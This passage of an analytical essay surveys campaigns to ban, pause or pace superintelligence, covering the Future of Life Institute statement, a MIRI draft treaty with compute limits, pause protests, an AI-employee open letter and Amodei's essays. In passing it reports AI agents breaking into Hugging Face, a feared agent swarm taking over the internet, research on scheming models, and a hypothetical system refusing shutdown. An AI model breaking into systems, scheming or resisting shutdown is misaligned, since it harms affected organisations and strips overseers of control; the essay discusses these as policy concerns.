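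The third reading is that the system does what people intend, which is also called alignment. The tests show almost nothing about this, because a system can stop when told to and still pursue the wrong goal until then. This reading can also conflict with the other two. If an operator orders a shutdown while the system is keeping a hospital running, a system that does what people intend might refuse, while a system that people can stop would shut down.

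Aguirre's own standard is more exact than any of these. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that a guarantee should give a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this when they publish expected times between failures. He hopes that developers can eventually prove mathematically that, say, a human can always shut a program down, although at present such proofs work only for quite short programs and simple properties. The developer in the example has a number but no good reason to think it will hold for a much more capable machine.

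The statement requires a "broad" and "scientific" consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, but it doesn't specify whose opinion counts, what share of experts must agree, or which institution would decide. Machine-learning researchers know most about the systems, but many of them work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, while safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power know more about guarantees and less about AI. Aguirre's essay sets out a more practical arrangement, in which developers make a formal safety case, independent groups audit it, and a regulator issues or refuses a licence before development begins. The statement's signatories haven't committed to this or any other procedure.

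Lifting the ban would require the public's agreement as well as the scientists'. The call sets no threshold for public agreement either, though on launch day the institute released a US poll that it took as evidence that public support was missing.

### What critics said, and what they heard back

The most substantial exchange about the statement took place on social media in the days after its launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who sided with the statement, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. He places the statement between the 2023 sentence about extinction and the pause letter of the same year, because it is more prescriptive than the first but doesn't ask anyone to stop work immediately, as the second did.

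Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thought the statement was silly and counterproductive. He complained that people were signing a sentiment, and that any actual policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded that the statement wasn't a detailed policy proposal and said that much work remained. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of value as a first step, because people who have learned that they agree can then work out a plan.

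Ball answered, with some justification, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. An inspector can walk into a factory and see a ten-year-old at a loom. A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before the thing exists, so inspectors need to know in advance which projects would lead to it. Campaigners can gather support before the definition is settled, but it will be needed soon afterwards.

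Ball objected most to the word "until". He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. A ban that lasts until somebody proves safety seemed worse to him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had imagined that whoever wrote the statement meant the clause as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Kokotajlo signed the statement but was guessing about its drafting, which the launch release doesn't describe.

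The supporters also disagreed about how much proof the clause demands. One of them, Simeon, argued that societies routinely ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought developers would instead have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. This much disagreement between supporters about the standard will make it hard to recognise a consensus on whether a system has met it.

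Like ControlAI's plan, the statement could amount to a permanent ban. Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a request for adequate safety measures. But in the same release, Tegmark said experts want to "ban" superintelligence, and the institute's newsletter used the same word in its headline. Some signatories don't sound as if they are waiting for the conditions to be met. Moore and Yuval Noah Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

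Aguirre's essays make a permanent ban look more likely, because scientists who accept the comparison with a fern could never honestly agree that the first condition holds. He does allow that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care, might in theory stay under control. He also argues that waiting would sacrifice little, because humanity can collect the benefits later and almost everyone will still be alive to enjoy them. People with a fatal illness might disagree, and Aguirre admits that slower progress on cures is "a real cost".

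A ban also faces the problem of rival states. Ball argued that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that an organisation strong enough to prevent this would hold dangerous power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd coming from Krishnan, who had said he didn't expect even human-level AI any time soon. If Krishnan is right about that, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years.

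Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of technology and signed the statement, answered that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it can't control. He added that President Xi had asked for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The reply works only if governments accept Aguirre's argument, because a state that expects superintelligence to obey it has every reason to race. A state would have a reason to sign a treaty if it expected to lose control along with everyone else. Warnings about extinction can also support a treaty, but the argument about control bears more directly on what a government hopes to gain.

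One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who had signed the call, argued that the ban should also cover human-level AI, because turning it into superintelligence might take only more hardware. Another reader replied that too few people would have agreed to a ban that broad.

### What enforcement could involve

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long doubted that anyone will solve alignment in time, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents the treaty as what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. It is one organisation's interpretation, and signing the statement doesn't commit anybody to it.

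The draft covers AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Since no inspector could wait to find out whether a system qualifies, the draft regulates the computation that goes into training, counted in arithmetic operations:

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
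| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

A lower ceiling of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, so the treaty would forbid companies to train new models at a scale they had already reached. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the level already reached.

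Andrea Miotti's plan for ControlAI also sets its upper threshold at 10^24. Aguirre's essay proposes a hard limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27, with liability and licensing for dangerous systems below it. All three proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence until people can control it, but they would permit very different industries in the meantime.

Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. The limit is low enough that someone with a hidden cluster just under it could train a small model, but a forbidden one would take impractically long. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in roughly a week but would need about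 two years to reach 10^24.

The arithmetic holds only as long as training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of less than 4 × 10^22 operations would achieve what took 10^24 at the start, and the hidden cluster could finish it in about a month. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although its drafters call research bans "normally a bad idea". They think the restriction is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

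Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. The drafters think a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, which suggests they might support extreme measures to prevent one.

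Much of this bears out Ball's prediction that the details would not feel nice to sign. The drafters agree with him that only global enforcement would work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also admit that chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. Aguirre has nearly the opposite worry, that nobody would control a superintelligence. The two worries are compatible only as alternative outcomes.

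Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. They expect the full ban might last decades. Before lifting it, governments might look for a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. The list includes a rough equivalent of the statement's first condition, with "alignment" in place of "controllably", but it leaves out public buy-in. A council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus, so either government could presumably keep the ban in place after the scientists had agreed.

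## How have the pause movements used the idea of losing control?

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly publish documents and collect signatures. The pause movements also march, chant and sometimes block doors. They want AI companies to stop training more powerful systems, but they disagree about when training could resume.

PauseAI, an international group, began in 2023 and has an American sister organisation, PauseAI US. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) demanded a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until people can build such systems safely and "keep them under democratic control". Four months later, PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems" but kept the phrase about democratic control.

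PauseAI's two conditions resemble those in the Future of Life Institute's later statement, but PauseAI specifies "democratic" control. It would object even to a superintelligence that obeyed a company's every order, because the group considers such a system too powerful for any single company or country to control. Its proposal adds that governments should never allow the training if nobody can solve the alignment problem. The pause could therefore last forever, as could the institute's prohibition.

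PauseAI wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In the 2024 version of its proposal, a system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The computation limit is ten times the one in Andrea Miotti's first plan for ControlAI.

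### Blocking doors and making promises

Stop AI began in 2024 in Oakland, California. In its proposal, the group asks governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently to prevent "human extinction, mass job loss, and many other problems". In another text, it calls for the shutdown of OpenAI.

Stop AI favours civil disobedience, which UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares to the methods of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In October 2024 the group planned a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's office. An organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract attention, but that stopping AI would require many communities to act together. The organiser added that Stop AI works only with people committed to non-violence.

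Police have arrested some members of Stop AI for blocking OpenAI's doors. According to the Wikipedia article *Stop AI*, one of the group's leaders said that a co-founder punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. The co-founder then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices for fear of violence. Stop AI expelled the co-founder.

Stop The AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, makes a more modest demand. It wants the head of every major AI company to publicly promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. Trazzi had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office.

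The promise is meant for companies that may be willing to stop, but not alone. If two companies are both in that position, each can promise to stop if the other does, and then both can stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), however, compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by carrying on while the other stops. Each therefore has a reason to break its promise secretly. Trazzi's demand thus depends heavily on the word "credibly", and companies would need a way to check on each other.

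A conditional promise is also easy to make. Anthropic made a similar one in June 2026, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter TechTrenches, dismissed it as a pledge the company would never have to keep because at least one rival would always refuse.

### How large the protests were

The crowds at pause protests have been small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* reports that a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and that the London march of February 2026 was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen. PauseAI organised that march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops.

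| Date | Place | Main organiser | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop The AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop The AI Race | Between 200 and 400 |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop The AI Race | About 150 |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Pause AI UK | Hundreds |

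Pull the Plug put the February total at 500, counting everyone who came during the day or to the assembly afterwards. The March figure is Trazzi's own. For July, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400, and *San Francisco*, from the partisan German site RF-News, gives about 350. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. London's protests clearly grew after 2025. San Francisco's show no steady trend, although the November rally was one of about 20 the organiser had announced for the same campaign.

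### Which words they used

A small sample gives some idea of the vocabulary: PauseAI's 2024 proposal, a page on which PauseAI asks members of the public about their concerns, the opening of Stop AI's proposal, Stop The AI Race's one-sentence demand, and twelve placards that reporters quoted from the San Francisco march in July 2026 and the London march in November. The sample includes nothing by PauseAI US, and reporters tend to quote the placards they find striking. The table shows which of these texts mention each subject by name, not how often the movement as a whole does so.

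| Text | Control | Extinction | Job losses | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PauseAI's page for the public | No | No | No | Yes |
| Opening of Stop AI's proposal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop The AI Race's demand | No | No | No | No |
| Twelve placards | None | One | None | None |

Demonstrators outside Anthropic's offices in November chanted for "human control", and the slogan "Don't let AI decide your future" is about control without using the word. Other slogans are about people dying. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports a placard that read "AI is an extinction threat". "Survival over profits" and "In a race off a cliff no one wins", both from San Francisco, are on the same theme but don't mention extinction, so counting words understates how often the theme appears.

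PauseAI's page for the public, *We want to hear from you*, describes the danger as "large-scale harm" from companies releasing systems that are not yet reliably safe and properly governed. A reader could agree with all of it without having heard of superintelligence.

Marchers were often blunter than the websites. Yeni Şafak quoted three people from the London march in November, and all three feared that AI could wipe out humanity. One, a 60-year-old called Alastair, expected a "loss of control of humanity" first and, in the worst case, extinction.

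Pull The Plug's slogan is "Let People Control AI". In the group's account, AI is already under control, but the wrong people have that control, and it wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". Its complaints are about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres.

### Should a pause movement start with jobs and art?

Working with groups such as Pull the Plug raises the question of whether to recruit people through harms that are already visible and bring up extinction later. PauseAI's organisers had argued over this before.

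A newcomer to the subject argued in an online discussion that campaigners should start with job losses, deepfakes and the concentration of power, because people can see these problems. He thought people would stare blankly if told that software might take the planet apart atom by atom. If campaigners won something on the visible problems first, he argued, their supporters would gain hope and might listen to the larger warning. He also said constant alarm tires people who feel they can't change anything.

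A PauseAI organiser replied that he had once believed something similar. He had compared it to veganism, where people who give up meat for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments too. After thinking it over for about a year, he abandoned the idea for two reasons.

The first was that it hadn't worked. He had persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists against generative AI, with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The second was that success would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

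The first reason is based on a few attempts, and the organiser admitted that he didn't know why they failed. Perhaps artists who resent AI see no connection between their work and a halt to training, or perhaps the posts were dull. The second reason would hold even if recruitment were easy. At the February march, a musician told Transformer that he would like a licensing scheme that allowed only legitimate uses of AI. A government could introduce such a scheme and companies could still build a superintelligence for approved customers.

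The organiser concluded that PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does, though he didn't rule out protests about other things. When PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul, PauseAI gave extinction as a reason to care in its signs, speeches and comic sketch. The newcomer said the reply had shifted his view slightly.

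PauseAI hasn't applied this rule everywhere, as its page for the public shows. At the February march, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told a mixed crowd that they did not agree on everything, listed their concerns as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity", and asked them to agree only on slowing down. Such a coalition avoids part of the organiser's problem, since a musician can march beside PauseAI without adopting its view of extinction. It might still break up if a government met the musicians' demands before PauseAI's.

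### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, using "pacing" as a milder word than "pause". The letter warned that AI might improve so fast that it outran people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It was particularly concerned that AI would soon automate AI research, so that each generation of systems would help build the next one faster.

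Like the 2023 pause letter, the employees' statement uses the language of control and doesn't mention extinction. The 2023 signatories wanted laboratories to stop for at least six months. The employees instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

News reports often missed the difference between asking for a slowdown and asking for the means to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that the employees had urged the government to slow the pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more precisely described a request for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary.

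A copy of the letter saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on its first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two non-profits that helped to organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic also issued statements supporting it.

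The signatories had very different ideas about what they were supporting. In a comment quoted in Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

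Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording made this possible. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he praised the letter for separating preparation from action, choosing "pacing" over "pause, slowdown or shutdown", and not stating the full extent of the danger. He would have liked it to be more explicit about the threat to human survival, but expected that fewer people would then have signed.

### Amodei's essay

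Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that this could "outrun our ability to understand and control" it. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of badly aligned agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

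His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let outside evaluators monitor it and publish their findings without its editorial control. Slowing down depended on others. The second step would need an exemption from US competition law so that rivals could make agreements. For the third, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the Cold War treaties limiting nuclear missiles.

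According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that progress should slow. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies could begin without waiting for the exemption. Others questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on Amodei's advice when his company was winning.

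Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, he said, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would be very useful with current models. Campaigners who wanted a pause in 2023 could reply that the extra time was also for writing rules and setting up regulators, which didn't require more capable models.

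### How pacing differs from stopping

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A second essay, published on 30 November, quantified the difference between pacing and halting. TechTrenches reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and that Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

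Suppose a company takes 182 days to build each model with help from the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 196 days and slow progress by about 7%. A 90-day wait would slow it by a third. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could continue its research with older models in the meantime.

Under PauseAI's proposal, a company could not begin training its next model until the conditions were met. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would let it train new models as long as it wasn't developing superintelligence. Pacing would let it develop superintelligence, but later. Fear of losing control can support any of the three policies, so we can't infer which one someone wants from their agreement about the danger.

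TechTrenches is scornful of the whole exercise and complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since only the company knew the original date and only it decides when the safety work is finished. Evaluators with real access might partly answer this objection.

The pause groups kept asking for a halt. Pause AI UK marched in London ten weeks after Amodei's first essay, and one marcher, Alastair, told an interviewer that "we need to pause now". Another, Chris, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people could do it safely.

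In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't provide enough time. A pause would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, which is a form of pacing.

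## Why choose control over alignment or extinction?

Supporters of a short delay, a long pause and a permanent ban have all warned about losing control of AI, but few have explained why they chose the word "control". Four reasons seem plausible. Campaigners have stated some of them, and the rest are inferences from what the campaigns do.

| Possible reason for saying "control" | Stated or inferred? |
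|---|---|
| It needs no technical explanation, while "alignment" does | Inferred, although campaigners do advise against jargon |
| It fits familiar rules for aircraft, drugs and bridges | Stated as an argument for regulation, inferred as a reason for the word |
| Official sources already warn of loss of control, so an advocate can cite them | Stated |
| People with different fears can sign the same text | Inferred, although organisers are proud of how varied their signatories are |

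### A word that needs no glossary

Leticia García Martínez, an adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians about AI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with the subject, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. She tells other advocates to replace confusing jargon, such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", with plain explanations. She also wants politicians to be able to repeat the argument themselves, because constituents and colleagues will ask them why they signed.

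García Martínez doesn't put "alignment" on her list of confusing words or say that ControlAI preferred "control" to it. Still, "control" would suit her, because an MP can tell a constituent that nobody knows how to control these machines without first having to explain what "misalignment" means in AI.

The word "control" also saves less explaining than it seems to, because people know what losing control means but few see how it could happen with a computer program. García Martínez tells politicians that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers don't write its abilities line by line and can't easily see how it works inside. She also shows them research on AI systems that scheme. Even so, one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", some people assumed that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme, and a parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop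 anything dangerous.

People outside the campaigns have argued more openly for the word "control". *Don't Call It AI Alignment*, an online essay by someone who isn't an AI researcher, objects to "alignment" because people disagree about which values an AI should have. About 70% of respondents to the writer's informal Twitter poll voted no, which the writer took as a sign that even many utilitarians wouldn't want an AI aligned only with utilitarianism. The essay instead calls for an AI "that won't kill us all" and that leaves humanity in control of its future, so its case for control also relies on the risk of extinction.

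The first reader to reply agreed with the essay. Another pointed out that researchers use "control" and "alignment" for different things. A third thought that "safety", the essay's preferred name for the field, also had problems, because an AI guaranteed never to conquer humanity might still kill thousands of people a year.

Another writer proposed on an internet forum that people say "uncontrollable AI" instead of "AGI" or "superintelligence". The writer argued that those terms are vague, remind people of science fiction, and start debates about whether a machine can be conscious. Several companies are also proud to be building what those terms describe, whereas few developers would defend uncontrollable AI. This is about as explicit as the case for the word "control" gets, but the campaigns have followed only half of the advice, since they talk about control and still put "superintelligence"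 in the texts they ask people to sign.

### Bridges, drugs and a minister in Munich

García Martínez presents the comparison with other industries as a formal argument. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, and those sectors have strict safety standards, so AI should have them too. Anyone who disagrees must say either that the existing standards are too strict or that AI is different. For politicians who want an example, she gives three. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load, drug companies must test a new medicine in several phases, and aviation regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.

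These are good arguments for regulating AI, but only the aircraft comparison has much to do with control. Nobody steers a bridge, and its engineer has to show that it won't fall down, so a campaigner could make the same comparison using only the word "safe". The link to control comes from a line she quotes from *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's policy plan, which treats controllability as a condition of safety. The comparison does count against "alignment", since a bridge has no goals for an inspector to assess.

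García Martínez also warns that the examples can distract from the main subject. A politician who knows about bridges may want to discuss them, and a briefing lasts only 45 minutes.

The third reason is that many authoritative sources acknowledge the risk of losing control. García Martínez, a campaigner, advises advocates to remember this when they raise the risk. She lists the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore consensus on research priorities, and a speech that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave at the Munich Security Conference in 2025. Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it "must be avoided at all costs". His speech is useful to lobbyists because a Labour MP who repeats the warning is agreeing with a minister from their own party.

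But some of this authority comes from the same few people. Kyle took his warning partly from the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Advocates who prefer to talk about extinction can also cite officials. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a report commissioned by the US State Department, in which the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that loss of control "could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". A lobbyist can use that quotation to raise both control and extinction.

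### Signing for different reasons

Nobody has shown that the word "control" brings people together. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter that the signatories of its superintelligence statement "span many backgrounds and beliefs", and Hardin called them a "politically diverse coalition" in the launch release, but neither attributed this diversity to the statement's wording.

Some people signed the statement even though they would have written it differently. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, yet he signed a text that mentions extinction only in its preamble, after jobs and civil liberties. According to Mowshowitz, Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". Mowshowitz signed for the same reason.

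The word "control" may have done little to attract such a wide range of signatories. It was one item in a long list that gave each of them something to worry about. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction had no such list and didn't mention control, yet the heads of rival companies signed it alongside some of the scientists who most wanted to restrain them.

Another reason to prefer control wording is that it claims less. Someone can accept that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and still doubt that it would kill everyone. The public may also be tired of warnings about the end of the world. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained of roughly 20 years of constantly being told that one thing or another was an existential crisis, and expected people to ignore warnings about AI until a real catastrophe happened. Both points are inferences about how an audience might react,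 and no campaigner seems to have given either as a reason for choosing the word.

### "Nobody will add their name"

If campaigners had simply replaced "extinction" with "control", the organisation ControlAI should be the clearest example, as it was advised to avoid the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when the group first showed its British campaign statement to several staffers and MPs, they all told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it."

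She found this discouraging and at times believed them. ControlAI kept the word in the first sentence anyway, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

García Martínez gives two reasons for not giving way on the word "extinction". The first is honesty. She writes that leading experts describe the risk in these terms and that she does not want to change their message. A lobbyist who softens the story for one politician will also lose that politician's trust when the versions don't match. The second is evidence. When she gets feedback, she asks how many people it came from, and she demands more evidence to change something she cares about deeply than to change a detail. She evidently considered the word "extinction" essential, but she is quite willing to compromise on details. Elsewhere in the essay, she compares a policy to a building and tells advocates not to lose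 the permit by insisting on a particular windowsill.

The rule about evidence is sensible, but it also lets a campaigner ignore almost any early criticism of a message she likes. The rule worked for ControlAI, but campaigns that followed it and kept a bad slogan are less likely to have published essays about it.

### Quoting first and explaining afterwards

ControlAI got politicians' signatures without telling them that AI would kill them. In her 2025 essay, García Martínez prefers to start with a fact that she thinks nobody can dispute: Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. She argues that an advocate who starts with "AI poses an extinction risk" will be asked "How so?" and must then prove an alarming claim without being an authority.

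The rest of the conversation goes roughly like this:

1. She hands over the list of people who signed the 2023 statement and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are.
2. She points out the heads of the major AI companies. Politicians read down the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there.
3. If they look surprised or uncomfortable, she says that she felt the same, and that she asked herself what was driving the concern.
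4. Only then does she explain how companies develop AI and why people might lose control of it.

Some politicians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She answers that many of the scientists have no such interest, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public.

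The written statement treats extinction the same way, since on that subject its signatories agree only that eminent people have warned of it. Signing a statement that mentions extinction is therefore much less risky than the staffers had supposed. They may have imagined an MP having to defend the claim on the radio, but an MP who signed could refer the interviewer to Hinton. However, a list of people who signed a warning doesn't show how many experts declined to sign it, so a politician who sees only the list could think that the experts all agree.

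García Martínez recommends much the same approach for loss of control, but quoting Kyle and the international reports instead of Hinton. Quoting an authority makes either claim easier to raise, so the method's success is little evidence of which word works better.

### What the hundred signatures can't settle

The staffers and MPs said that nobody would sign, but some parliamentarians did. A milder text might still have drawn more signatures. There is no way to tell from ControlAI's campaign in Britain, which used only one text. If 100 parliamentarians signed a statement about extinction, perhaps 150 would have signed one about safety, or perhaps only 60, because a milder text would have given them no reason to hurry.

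The signatures also had other causes. García Martínez reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, and that recruiting became easier after 40 or 50. By then, supporters were introducing her to colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs through ControlAI's email tool. She also credits outside events, such as the large-scale creation of sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate. All of this would presumably have helped a milder statement too.

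ControlAI could have run an experiment comparing two texts, but it would have detected only a large effect. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, so she could have shown each text to 70 offices. If about a third signed in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points. The two groups would also have talked to each other. Counting signatures would also have missed part of her stated aim, which was to make the risk of extinction common knowledge in Parliament. A statement that left out that risk would not have achieved this, however many people signed it.

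In its publications, ControlAI generally uses both words, with loss of control as the cause and extinction as the possible result. Its website says that "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us" and, in the next sentence, that building superintelligence would "risk our extinction as a species". Similarly, *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, an article by the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, in the British magazine The Spectator, warns that the technology is accelerating "beyond anyone's ability to control it", and the author note says that ControlAI is working "to keep humanity in control". *Andrea Miotti*, a profile on the group's website, offers journalists "easily palatable explanations" and gives the risk of extinction as the reason for a ban.

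### The case for saying that everyone will die

MIRI has gone much further. In September 2025 its president Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states the extinction risk directly. "It" refers to superintelligence.

The book followed MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, in which MIRI said it wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its communications manager wrote that several people had told her team to be "more diplomatic and less bold" and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider respectable. MIRI replied that it wanted to "shatter" the window. It argued that plenty of other groups were already giving the public a watered-down message, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that governments would never take such drastic measures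 unless they understood why.

Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for being blunt:

- People notice dishonesty. Someone who argues about a side issue while privately worrying about extinction will sound slightly wrong, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something.
- Bluntness gets a better reception. At one dinner, guests who were worried about AI talked about terrorists using it. An elected official replied that his own fear was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.
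- Solving other problems doesn't solve this one. A good law on deepfakes would leave companies free to build superintelligence.
- There may not be time to begin with familiar harms and lead people gradually to the unfamiliar one.

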